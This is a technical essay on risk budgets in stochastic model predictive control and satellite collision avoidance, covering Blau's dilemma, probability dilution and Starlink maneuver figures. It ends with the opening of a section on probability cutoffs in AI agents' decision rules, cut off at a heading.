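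The theorem in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) covers convex problems, and the two-route example shows how a fixed penalty weight can fail in nonconvex ones. Route B's cost is 10 units lower than route A's. Suppose the controller has a 1% risk budget and adds a penalty to the cost for each percentage point above it. If route B's risk is 1.5%, the penalty must be at least 20 per point to keep the controller on route A. If route B's risk is 1.01%, it must be at least 1,000. The required weight grows without limit as route B's risk approaches the budget from above, so no fixed weight is exact in every case. A penalty of 20 per point removes the sudden jump in total cost only because it lets the controller use a forbidden route when a permitted one exists.

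*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) applies a different kind of penalty, to the starting state. The controller plans from a nearby state that has a permitted plan, and the penalty grows with the distance between that state and the measured one. With a large enough penalty, the vehicle would plan as if it were 13.3 cm from the line, the closest position from which it can reach 23.3 cm. This method makes the value function continuous even if it was discontinuous before. If the measured position shifts by a millimeter, the controller can keep the same substitute state and plan, with only a slight change in the penalty. The plan can still jump, however, and the method limits the total size of violations instead of their probability.

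Using a substitute state has a practical advantage over ordinary soft constraints, which usually still require the plan to end in a fixed safe region. In a simulation of a mass on a spring, this requirement kept two soft-constrained controllers from finding any plan from a distant starting state, while the controller with the substitute state found one. From a closer start, soft constraints reduced violations by 5% to 8% but scored slightly worse on the control objective.

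### Handing over to a backup controller

A backup controller takes over when the main one has no permitted plan. For the vehicle, it might brake hard and turn the steering away from the wall as fast as it can. The risk of crossing the line at the next step is again 2.9%, the lowest any controller can achieve, but braking may make a collision less severe.

The handover creates a new discontinuity at the edge of the feasible set. At 13.3 cm from the line, the vehicle has a permitted plan and continues at cruising speed, but at 13.2 cm it has none and brakes. Gusts and measurement errors near this edge can then cause chattering, as in the safety filters described earlier. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) proposes reducing the switching by mixing some of the safety command into the performance command before safety requires it.

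The controller in *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints* (2023) shifts continuously to the backup command as a measure of safety or feasibility falls below a threshold. The vehicle might start braking gently at 20 cm and reach full braking at 13.3 cm. A 1 mm error would then change the braking force by about 1.5% of its maximum instead of 100%. But the vehicle would also slow down in many places where it has a permitted plan.

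Hysteresis avoids blending two commands, which can produce a bad command even when both are good. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes a blended controller that is provably safe but behaves poorly near the boundary, because the main controller commands forward motion while the backup commands maximum braking.

### What each answer gives up

| Response at 9 cm from the line | Sideways move | Risk at the next step | What it gives up |
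|---|---|---|---|
| Plan from the predicted state | 9.5 cm | 3.2% | The latest measurement, in the constraints |
| Relax the limits as little as possible, in one stage or two | 10 cm | 2.9% | The stated limit |
| Use a penalty that is too small to be exact | Up to 10 cm | 2.9% or more | The stated limit, even when the vehicle could meet it |
| Switch to a backup that brakes | 10 cm | 2.9% | Continuity |

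The sideways moves hardly differ, because a vehicle this close to the line has few useful options. The choice of response has more effect on what the operator can claim about the system. Only the first response preserves a limit on the share of violations across all runs, by tolerating more than 1% in the runs that go badly. Minimal relaxation gives no such guarantee, but it records how far the controller departed from the limit each time. Deori and colleagues note that an operator can inspect the allowances to see this. If they are often above zero, the budget or the vehicle's normal distance from the wall needs to change.

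## Risk budgets over repeated decisions

A controller can keep every plan within its risk budget and still be likely to fail eventually. If each of 100 independent periods has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 63.4%

To keep the total at 1%, each period could have only a 0.01% chance of failure.

Replanning makes the total risk harder to work out because the plans overlap, and the same budget per plan can allow very different risks over a whole trip. Suppose a controller makes a new 20-step plan in every cycle, each with a 1% risk budget, and carries out only the first step. The vehicle has a 63% chance of failing within 100 cycles (ten seconds at ten cycles a second) if every plan puts all its risk in the first step. That chance falls to 4.9% if every plan spreads its risk evenly, because the vehicle then takes a risk of only 0.05% per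 cycle.

### One budget for the whole mission

The designer can instead set one budget for the whole mission. Suppose a drone flies two legs and can fly each one fast, with a 0.8% chance of a crash, or slow, with a 0.2% chance. Flying fast on both legs gives a total risk of 1.59%, and flying fast on only one gives 0.998%. With a mission budget of 1%, the drone can fly fast only once, so it chooses the first leg, where speed saves more time.

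If the controller checks the second leg against a fresh 1% budget after a safe first leg, it will fly fast again, and the whole mission will have carried a 1.59% risk. To stay within the mission budget, it must count the 0.8% risk it has already taken, even though the drone survived it. That leaves about 0.2% for the second leg, so the drone has to fly slowly, although another drone starting its mission from the same place could fly fast.

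Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, give a general way to keep such accounts. They require

Pr(safe at every step from 1 to N | initial state) ≥ S

where N is the last step of the mission. At each later step, the controller calculates the remaining safety probability, which is the chance that the rest of the mission will be safe from the current state. Averaged over all missions, with failed missions counted as zero, this probability stays constant as long as the plan does not change.

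For example, suppose 1,000 drones start with a plan that is 98% safe. After the first step, 10 have crashed, 890 have a 99.5% chance of completing the rest of the plan safely, and 100 have met strong gusts and have about a 94.5% chance. The average across all 1,000 is still 98%.

When the controller replans, the new plan's chance of staying safe must be at least c times that of the rest of the old plan, where c is at most 1. With c = 0.99, a drone that met a gust needs a plan with at least a 93.6% chance of staying safe, while a luckier drone needs at least 98.5%. As in the method by Bartos and colleagues, the required chance falls after bad luck and rises after good luck, and the controller may always keep the old plan.

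Each revision can multiply the mission's probability of success by as little as c, so the guarantee is

Pr(safe mission) ≥ S₀·c₁·c₂·…·c_(N−1)

where S₀ is the safety required of the first plan. A factor that looks harmless can make this guarantee very weak. With S₀ = 99%, 100 steps and c = 0.99 at each revision, the guaranteed probability of success is only 36.6%, the same as for a 1% budget renewed 100 times. For long missions, c has to be almost exactly 1.

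Wang and Gros tested the method on 11-step missions with S₀ = 98% and c = 0.99, which guarantees a success rate of at least 88.6%. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. They attribute the difference to the scenario approach they used to enforce the limit. The method needs a mission with a fixed end, and they leave horizons shorter than the mission to future work.

### Discounting later violations

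A machine that runs indefinitely has no final step, and if it has even a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step, the expected number of violations grows without limit. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, keep the total finite by giving later violations less weight:

p₀ + γ·p₁ + γ²·p₂ + … ≤ e

Here p_k is the probability of a violation at step k, calculated at the start, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 10 counts 0.35 times as much as one at the start, and a violation at step 50 counts 0.005 times as much.

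After each measurement, the controller adjusts the old plan for the latest disturbance and calculates an upper bound on that plan's discounted violations from then on. This bound becomes the new limit, ε_k, so the adjusted old plan is always permitted, even when disturbances are unbounded. The limit rises after a disturbance that makes violations more likely and falls after a favorable one.

The controller computes the bound with Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean and covariance of the disturbances. If y_k measures how far the state is from zero and a violation means y_k ≥ t, then Pr(y_k ≥ t) is at most the average of y_k²/t². Yan and colleagues prove that

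γ·(expected ε_(k+1)) ≤ ε_k − y_k²/t²

The last term adds at least 1 whenever a violation occurs. Summing these inequalities over time shows that the controller meets the original constraint if the first limit is e. As with the mission-wide budget, the guarantee holds on average over all runs from the initial state.

The limit can also grow without any bad luck, because dividing by γ gives more weight to violations that were once far away. In their example, γ is 0.9, e is 3.5 and the weights add up to 10, so the limit allows a 35% chance of a violation at every step. It would also allow ten safe steps followed by a certain violation at every later step, because the later weights add up to only 3.49. *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2020) describes the discount factor as a trade-off between short-term and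 long-term behavior. That may suit a process that can recover from violations, but a limit that mostly protects the start of a journey is of little use to a passenger.

Over 1,000 runs of 100 steps in the 2018 simulation, the controller's discounted total was about 0.83, well below the permitted 3.5. The paper attributes the gap to the conservative bound given by Chebyshev's inequality.

### Keeping a running average

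Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, count the violations that have actually happened. In the simplest version, the controller limits

(violations so far)/(steps so far)

to a set level ξ. If the average is at or below ξ, its expected value after the next step must also be at most ξ. If the average is above ξ, the controller must bring it back toward that level with probability 1. The general version can measure the size of each violation and give older ones less weight.

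Suppose a heating system may let a room get too cold in 10% of steps, and 50 steps have passed. The probability p of a violation at the next step must satisfy

(violations so far + p)/51 ≤ 10%

| Violations in 50 steps | Average so far | Permitted probability at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 16% | α, a limit the designer sets at or below 10% |

Each step without a violation adds 10 percentage points to the permitted probability. After five violations in 50 steps and nine more steps without one, the permitted probability reaches 100%, and the controller may let the room get too cold to save energy. After eight violations in 50 steps, with α = 5%, the average violation rate would take about 60 steps to return to 10%.

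The running-average limit loosens after few violations and tightens after many, because it controls how often violations occur in a single run. The other two methods do the opposite. They control an average over all possible runs, so an unlucky run may continue at a higher risk while lucky runs stay safer.

Korda and colleagues give building climate control, data-center cooling and wind-turbine fatigue as applications. Their method requires bounded disturbances and extra constraints to ensure that a permitted plan exists at the next step. It is unsuitable for limiting crash risk, because a vehicle that has crashed cannot offset the crash with later safe trips, and a record of safe trips does not justify allowing a crash.

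### Plans that change on reconsideration

A controller is time-inconsistent if the plan that was best at the start is no longer best, or no longer permitted, when the controller re-evaluates it midway. The drone that checks its second leg against a fresh budget is time-inconsistent because it planned to fly that leg slowly but then flies it fast. A controller whose plan exceeds the budget after a gust is also time-inconsistent.

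*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) shows a related problem with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. A CVaR limit can reject a plan at the start even though the plan will be acceptable at the next stage however the first stage turns out.

For example, suppose the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes must not be past a marked line. The vehicle is equally likely to reach either of two places. From the first, it ends 10 cm past the line one time in three and stops 12 cm short otherwise, so the average of its worst two-thirds is 1 cm short. From the second, it always stops 1 cm short. Each place meets the constraint on its own. When the outcomes are combined, however, the worst two-thirds consist of the 10 cm overshoot and every outcome from the second place. Their average is 1.75 cm past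 the line, so the controller rejects the plan. An ordinary chance constraint can't reject a plan that is acceptable from both places, because the overall probability of failure is the average of the probabilities from the two places.

Chow and Pavone address time inconsistency by treating the remaining risk limit as part of the state. At each step, the controller chooses an action and assigns a limit to every state that might follow. For a failure probability, the chance of failing now plus the average of these later limits must stay within the current limit. In the drone example, the controller would assign a limit of about 0.2% to the second leg, and the slow option would still be best when the drone got there. The controller now follows its original plan, but it can choose different actions for two vehicles in the same position because of what happened to them earlier.

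### Haviv's example

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, argues that this dependence on the past can itself be unreasonable. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends at random on the current state and the chosen action. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce Haviv's example, in which the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%:

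- From the start, the system has a 50% chance of entering a part of the process that earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. It cannot leave.
- Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the controller chooses between two actions.
- Action a earns $10 per step and spends at most 5% of the time in bad states.
- Action b earns $20 per step and spends 10% of the time in bad states.

Measured from the start, a plan to choose b would put the system in bad states ½·(20% + 10%) = 15% of the time, which exceeds the limit, so the controller has to plan on a. A system that started at y could choose b, because 10% is within the limit.

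The controller therefore gives up half its earnings at y to make up for the 20% of time in bad states that it has just avoided. Chong and colleagues calculate that the limit at y falls from 12.5% to 5%. With this limit, a is the best choice at y, so a form of Bellman's principle (the rest of a best plan is also best from any state the plan reaches) still holds. Chong and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, since the limit still depends on something that can no longer happen.

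They also give an example where the limit becomes absurdly loose. A person may be broke for an expected 30% of the time and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, careful spending leaves the person broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the limit after a win is

(30% − 0.99 × 20%)/0.01 = 1,020%

A mission-wide risk budget can allow a controller to accept certain failure after an unlikely event, because that failure adds no more to the total risk than the event's prior probability. With a budget of 1%, for example, a controller could accept certain failure after an event with a prior probability of 0.5%, provided all other cases added at most 0.5% to the total risk.

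Haviv's remedy is a sample-path constraint, which requires every run to meet the limit. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but no plan satisfies the constraint in Haviv's own example, because half the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues suggest applying the limit only to the parts of the process the decision can affect. The controller could then choose b at y, but the expected share of time in bad states would be 15%. Their suggestion suits a limit meant to guide decisions, but not one meant to cap total harm.

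### Blau's dilemma

New information can also change which decisions a risk budget permits. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) gave an example in which free information appears to have negative value, and perfect information is worth even less than partial information.

The following example reproduces the effect. A vehicle can take route A, which is safe and has a cost of 20, or route B, which has a cost of 10 but crosses a bridge that has a 1% chance of having collapsed. If the bridge has collapsed, a vehicle that takes route B will crash. With a risk budget of 1% and no further information, the controller chooses route B.

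Suppose a free sensor detects 60% of collapses and never gives a false alarm. When it reports a collapse, the risk on route B is 100%, so the controller must take route A. When it reports nothing, the risk is about 0.4%, so route B is permitted. With a perfect sensor, the controller would take route A whenever the bridge was down.

| Information | Expected cost | Chance of a crash | Apparent value of the information |
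|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% | – |
| Partial sensor | 10.06 | 0.4% | −0.06 |
| Perfect sensor | 10.10 | 0% | −0.10 |

A controller that could choose whether to turn on the sensor would leave it off, because this keeps the expected cost lowest and the risk within the budget. The sensor appears to make things worse because the objective doesn't count the benefit of reducing crash risk below the 1% limit. Perfect information raises the expected cost by 0.10 and removes a 1% chance of a crash, so it is worth having whenever a crash costs more than 10 units. If the controller used a fixed penalty for crash risk instead of a budget, free information could never have negative value, since the controller could ignore it and do as well as before. Under a risk budget, the controller can't always ignore the information, because its earlier choice may exceed the budget once the risk is updated.

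The designer could avoid the negative value by applying the 1% budget to the average over all sensor readings. The controller could then turn on the sensor at no loss, but it would still take route B every time, even when the sensor showed that the bridge was down. This would save 10 units and keep the average risk at 1%, but no sensible operator would accept it. Applying the budget to each reading prevents this but leads to Blau's dilemma.

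### The replies to Blau

Charnes and Cooper (1975), who invented chance-constrained programming, objected in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* to the wider conclusions Blau drew from what Blau called a basic chance-constrained model. Blau had linked the dilemma to differences between Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics, and they complained that Blau's paper only hinted at these links. In the bridge example, the negative value appears when the controller applies the same budget after every signal and the objective leaves out the cost of failure. This result is too narrow to justify rejecting chance constraints in general.

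The argument continued for over a decade. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson compared chance constraints with models that include the cost of corrective action after the uncertain event, and concluded that chance-constrained programming was seriously deficient as a modeling technique. Charnes and Cooper responded in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that the paper analyzed a simple example incorrectly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson replied in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this point was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

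Jagannathan had tried to remove the dilemma by restating the problem as maximizing a utility function that assigns every outcome a value. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that the new problem was not equivalent to the original, so its good behavior did not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan, in *Response* (1987), offered a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), reviewed this exchange and still described the valuation of information under chance constraints as anomalous, using a numerical example from Jagannathan to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information in that framework.

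Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, list Blau's dilemma among the reasons for engineers to maximize expected utility instead of using chance constraints. They compare two product designs, one that just meets the required reliability and another that costs a penny more and never fails. A chance-constrained program always chooses the cheaper design, and they warn that the manufacturer could be liable if someone were injured. They acknowledge that engineers find utility functions hard to specify and so rarely use them. They therefore propose maximizing the probability that a design satisfies every constraint and also reaches an uncertain performance target. This avoids Blau's dilemma, but the engineer has to estimate the target's probability distribution instead of choosing a risk budget.

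## Satellite collision avoidance as a deployed case

Satellite operators also start each decision with a new risk budget. A satellite in low orbit repeatedly passes close to other satellites and debris, and its operator moves it when the computed probability of a collision exceeds a threshold. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, does this automatically. SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that its satellites maneuver when the probability is above 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. The satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2026.

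As in a chance-constrained controller, the threshold rules out the current path once the estimated risk exceeds it. But a chance-constrained controller limits the risk of a whole plan, while satellite operators usually test one encounter at a time. In its handbook of best practices for collision avoidance, NASA notes that operators could add up the risk of all upcoming encounters, but considers it generally acceptable to deal only with the one above the threshold, provided the maneuver doesn't push another above it.

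A chance-constrained controller would choose the permitted maneuver that uses the least fuel, which would probably leave the risk just under the limit. NASA instead recommends a maneuver that cuts the risk to about 3.2 in a million, roughly a thirtieth of the standard threshold of 100 in a million. A satellite with a risk of 99 in a million stays on its path, while one at 101 in a million moves and ends up much safer.

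### How operators compute the probability

Tracking data give a predicted position for each object at the moment of closest approach, with a covariance matrix for the error. The standard calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract one predicted position from the other and, if the errors are independent, add the two covariance matrices.
2. Ignore the direction of the relative velocity. The objects pass each other so fast that their paths are almost straight, so only the miss distance in the plane perpendicular to that direction matters.
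3. Add up the probability that the true miss falls within a circle of radius R, the combined radius of the two objects.

With an estimated miss of (d₁, d₂) and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the probability is

P = 1/(2π·s₁·s₂) · ∬ exp(−(y₁ − d₁)²/(2s₁²) − (y₂ − d₂)²/(2s₂²)) dy₁ dy₂

where the integral covers the circle. If both standard deviations equal s and s is much larger than R, this is close to

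P ≈ R²/(2s²) · exp(−D²/(2s²))

where D is the estimated miss distance.

Suppose R is 10 m, D is 400 m and s is 500 m. The collision probability is 145 in a million, so an operator with the standard threshold of 100 in a million plans a maneuver. New tracking then reduces s to 300 m. If D stayed at 400 m, the probability would rise to 228 in a million. But the new data also move the estimated miss, typically by √(500² − 300²) = 400 m in each direction. Under the assumptions of the calculation, there is about a 54% chance that D is now more than 556 m, which would put the probability below the threshold and cancel the maneuver.

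The average collision probability over all possible updates stays at 145 in a million. Most updates lower the probability and the rest raise it, which is why most alarms fade as the encounter approaches.

*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) shows this pattern in NASA's records of about 11,000 encounters involving 12 of its satellites in 2017 and 2018. NASA's team typically receives new estimates three times a day. Among encounters with large position uncertainties, 59 had a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 three days before closest approach, 48 two days before and 33 one day before. These daily totals don't show how many encounters crossed the threshold or how often each one did. An encounter could also drop out of the count because better tracking reduced its position uncertainty, even if its collision probability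 stayed high.

### Probability dilution

Worse tracking can lower the computed probability. The table uses the same two objects, with an estimated miss of 400 m throughout.

| Standard deviation s | Computed probability, per million | Maneuver at 1 in 10,000? | Maneuver at 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.03 | no | no |
| 150 m | 64 | no | yes |
| 300 m | 228 | yes | yes |
| 500 m | 145 | yes | yes |
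| 1,000 m | 46 | no | yes |
| 15,000 m | 0.2 | no | no |

If s rises from 500 m to 1,000 m because a radar misses a pass, an operator with the standard threshold cancels the maneuver, although neither orbit has changed. Engineers call this probability dilution. Hejduk and colleagues compare it to two cars in a large parking lot. If you know only that both are somewhere in the lot, they are unlikely to be side by side, but you have no evidence that they are far apart.

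Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that this reveals a basic fault in the method, because the uncertainty is in the estimate, not in the satellite's motion. If a faulty thruster gave a satellite on a collision course a large random push, a collision would become less likely. Recalculating the satellite's path from worse data does not make a collision less likely.

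Their theorem generalizes the point to the usual kinds of continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. For any level of belief and any probability short of 100%, some false statement will receive at least that much belief with at least that probability. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that it can hold very little probability. The statement that the true value lies outside this region is false, but it almost always receives a high degree of belief. With poor tracking, "these satellites will not collide" is such a statement.

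Balch and colleagues also calculate how often a threshold misses a real collision. If two satellites are going to collide head-on, the estimated miss D comes entirely from tracking error, and exp(−D²/(2s²)) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that the computed probability stays below a threshold T is therefore

2T·(s/R)²

or 100% if this is greater than 1. The formula matches their results for 4.4 in 10,000, the level above which NASA's team classed encounters as high risk. The next table extends it to the other two thresholds.

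| s as a multiple of R | Missed at 4.4 in 10,000 | Missed at 1 in 10,000 | Missed at 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8% | 2% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 35% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold detects collisions with consistent reliability, and that lowering the threshold appears unproductive. The table supports the first conclusion, but the second seems too strong for a threshold as low as Starlink's. Balch and colleagues put typical uncertainties at hundreds of meters. For objects with a combined radius of 5 m and an uncertainty of 500 m, the standard threshold would miss every head-on collision, while Starlink's would miss 0.6%. Starlink's threshold would also trigger many maneuvers for encounters that would have been harmless.

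### The practitioners' replies

Balch and colleagues propose moving a satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap. The level of risk the operator accepts determines the size of the regions. Hejduk and colleagues tested a simplified version, with 95% regions, on the NASA encounters. One day before closest approach, it called for 335 maneuvers instead of 33. A milder alternative, which shrinks the assumed uncertainty until the probability peaks and then compares that peak with the threshold, called for 75. In one encounter, the ordinary probability was 0.69 in a million and the peak was 460 in a million. Starlink's threshold would have required a maneuver there even without correcting for dilution.

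Hejduk and colleagues recommend treating a diluted probability like any other. They argue that an operator should need positive evidence of danger before moving a satellite, because a maneuver interrupts the mission and a thruster can stick. They add that operators already accept collision risk from debris too small to track, which they estimate makes up about 95% of the objects that could destroy a satellite. Avoiding every doubtful encounter would therefore remove only a small part of the total risk, but a particular maneuver could still be worth making, because operators can avoid only the objects they track. Their case depends mainly on the tenfold increase in maneuvers.

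Two of the same practitioners later conceded part of the criticism. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman show that the standard calculation assumes every possible miss was equally likely before anyone tracked the objects, so its result may differ from the long-run share of such encounters that would end in a collision. They warn against adding up these probabilities to estimate long-term risk, but they don't conclude that operators should abandon the calculation.

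### Deadlines, margins and announced plans

NASA's procedure limits how often a late update can reverse a decision. According to NASA's public description, planning begins about three days before closest approach, but the final decision comes at the maneuver commitment point, usually 12 to 24 hours before. Earlier crossings of the threshold affect the planning but don't move the satellite, so it doesn't chatter between staying and moving. The deadline doesn't make the final test more accurate, however, and a small error can still change its result.

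An early maneuver needs less fuel, but waiting often makes it unnecessary. NASA's handbook says there is no clear rule for choosing the deadline, and that staffing or the disruption from a large maneuver often determines the choice.

Reducing the risk to well below the threshold makes a later update less likely to push it back over. In the example with s = 300 m, a miss distance of 556 m would just meet the standard threshold, while reducing the risk to 3.2 in a million requires about 960 m. Another update would have to reduce the estimated miss distance by about 400 m to bring the risk back above the threshold. The margin works like hysteresis, although NASA justifies its size with a study of lifetime collision risk that found diminishing returns from larger reductions.

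The handbook also tells operators of automated satellites to carry out a maneuver once they have announced it, even if they find a more efficient one, unless safety requires a change. US Space Command checks planned paths against its catalog only once every eight hours, and a plan that just misses one check may take up to 16 hours to clear. Other operators rely on the announced path in the meantime. If the operators of two approaching satellites both change course without telling each other, they could steer the satellites into a collision. SpaceX sometimes divides responsibility by time, so that a satellite passing through Starlink's orbits moves early and the Starlink satellite can still move later if the risk remains.

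Finally, the handbook tells operators to check whether the data are good enough to act on. For example, it generally rejects a prediction that extends further ahead than the tracking period it is based on. This guards against needless maneuvers, but poor tracking can then prevent a maneuver even when the computed probability is high.

### Starlink's thresholds and maneuver counts

SpaceX reports its maneuvers to the FCC twice a year. The figures below come from its July 2026 filing and from press accounts of earlier filings: *Starlink close encounters decrease despite ever-growing number of satellites*; Pultarova's *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months* (2024); Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025); and Altagrove's *SpaceX*.

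| Six months to | Threshold | Maneuvers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | 24,410 |
| May 2024 | 1 in a million | nearly 50,000 |
| November 2024 | probably 1 in a million | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | lowered, probably to 3 in 10 million | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 3 in 10 million | 207,152 |

The lower threshold explains most of the first doubling. Hugh Lewis, a space debris researcher, told Pultarova that Starlink would have made about 25,000 maneuvers in the half-year to May 2024 under the old threshold. The fleet grew from about 5,100 to 6,200 satellites in that period, but Lewis suspects that high solar activity offset the effect of this growth by clearing debris from nearby orbits.

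The near-tripling in early 2025 is harder to explain. De Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered the threshold again, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions about conditions in orbit. If a tenfold cut doubles the count, as it did in 2024, a cut from 1 in a million to 3 in 10 million would raise it by about 44%. The fleet grew by roughly an eighth every six months, from 6,200 satellites in May 2024 to just over 9,000 around the end of 2025. Even if the count rises with the square of the fleet's size, because each added satellite can meet all the others, this growth would add only another 27%. Together the two causes would raise the count by about 80%, but it actually rose by 185%. SpaceX also uses criteria based on miss distance, which may account for some of the difference, but it doesn't report how many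 maneuvers they trigger.

The threshold then stayed the same for a year, so it can't explain why the number of maneuvers rose by 3% in the first half-year and 39% in the second. SpaceX's reported rates of 36 and 46 maneuvers per satellite per year for its two generations imply an average fleet of about 9,800 satellites in the second half-year, so fleet growth probably explains only part of the 39%. Maneuvers by first-generation satellites rose by about 46%, even though SpaceX started to remove hundreds of them from orbit. A single Chinese satellite, Honghu-2, accounted for 1,143 maneuvers in the first half-year and 1,740 in the second. SpaceX had also announced that it would lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 km to 480 km during 2026, which changes the objects they pass close to.

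These figures count maneuvers, so they leave out reversed decisions. An encounter whose probability crossed the threshold five times and then fell without leading to a maneuver adds nothing to the total. The totals also don't show how many maneuvers were unnecessary. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an association for space safety, says satellites often dodge "ghosts" because operators can't predict air drag accurately.

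SpaceX's list of 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce its collision risk as intended is the closest thing to a record of unstable estimates. In 19 of them, predictions for the other object were too inconsistent, inaccurate or late. Five involved the same poorly tracked satellite, which has long booms. Because the list covers only these failures, it leaves out maneuvers that SpaceX planned and then canceled. Counting those would require the computed collision probability for each encounter at every update, which NASA's archive appears to contain for its own satellites.

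### Risk left below the threshold

Limiting the collision probability of each encounter doesn't limit the total over many encounters. Morris and colleagues added up the computed probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope from 2021 to 2024. Hubble can't maneuver, but they calculated that following NASA's rule would have reduced the total by only 32%, because most of it came from encounters with probabilities below 1 in 10,000. Their warning about adding up such probabilities also applies to this figure.

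Starlink's lower threshold catches many more of these encounters, but its fleet is also far larger. Lewis told Pultarova that each avoidance maneuver leaves a collision risk of about 1 in a million, and that Starlink will have made a million maneuvers as early as June 2027. Together, those maneuvers would leave a 63% chance of at least one collision. The 1-in-a-million figure looks too high for encounters whose initial risk only just exceeds 3 in 10 million, since a maneuver is unlikely to increase the risk. If SpaceX reduced each risk by NASA's factor of about 30, a million encounters at the threshold would leave a total risk of about 1%. SpaceX's filing gives neither the risk that remains after a maneuver nor the number of encounters for which its satellites don't maneuver.

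## AI agents that act on a probability cutoff

Starlink's satellites act on a collision risk only when its estimated probability exceeds a cutoff. An AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, could use a cutoff in the same way or a quite different one. With a refusal cutoff, the agent rejects any action whose risk of harm exceeds a limit, as a chance-constrained controller does. With a neglect cutoff, it ignores any possibility whose probability is below a limit and weighs the rest.

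Both rules switch abruptly, so a small estimation error can make an agent forfeit a benefit of any size at a refusal cutoff or overlook a harm of any size at a neglect cutoff. An agent with a 1% refusal cutoff that estimates a 0.99% risk as 1.01% loses the whole benefit of the action, whether that is 50 units or 5,000. Suppose another agent has a neglect cutoff of one in a million and faces a possible harm of a billion units. If it estimates the probability as 1.01 in a million, it counts an expected loss of 1,010 units. If it estimates 0.99 in a million, it counts no loss and would run the risk for a gain of 1 unit.

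A chance-constrained controller whose objective includes no penalty for failure forbids risks above ε and gives no weight to those below it.

### The case for ignoring small probabilities

Under standard decision theory, an agent should maximize expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a stranger who demands your wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill billions. If you give the threat a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, refusing leads to several deaths in expectation, so the theory implies that you should hand over the wallet. Giving the threat a lower probability doesn't avoid this conclusion for long, because the stranger can threaten something worse.

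Smith's other example is an absolute prohibition: many people think that no number of headaches cured could justify killing someone. If every headache is equally bad, expected utility theory can represent this view only by treating a death as infinitely bad. But then any chance of causing a death is infinitely bad too, so driving to the pharmacy for painkillers could not be justified, because the drive might kill a pedestrian. A person who ignores very small risks can keep the prohibition and still drive.

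The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in the 18th century, and two philosophers have revived the idea. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people should treat them as zero however large the stakes. Nicholas J. J. Smith takes a weaker position in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), holding that rational people may do so but don't have to (Kosonen, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, 2022).

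In the simplest version, the agent strikes out every outcome of an action A whose probability is below a cutoff t. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculates

value of A = Σ Pr(outcome | A, and no struck-out outcome occurs) × utility of the outcome

### Where to put the cutoff and how to divide the outcomes

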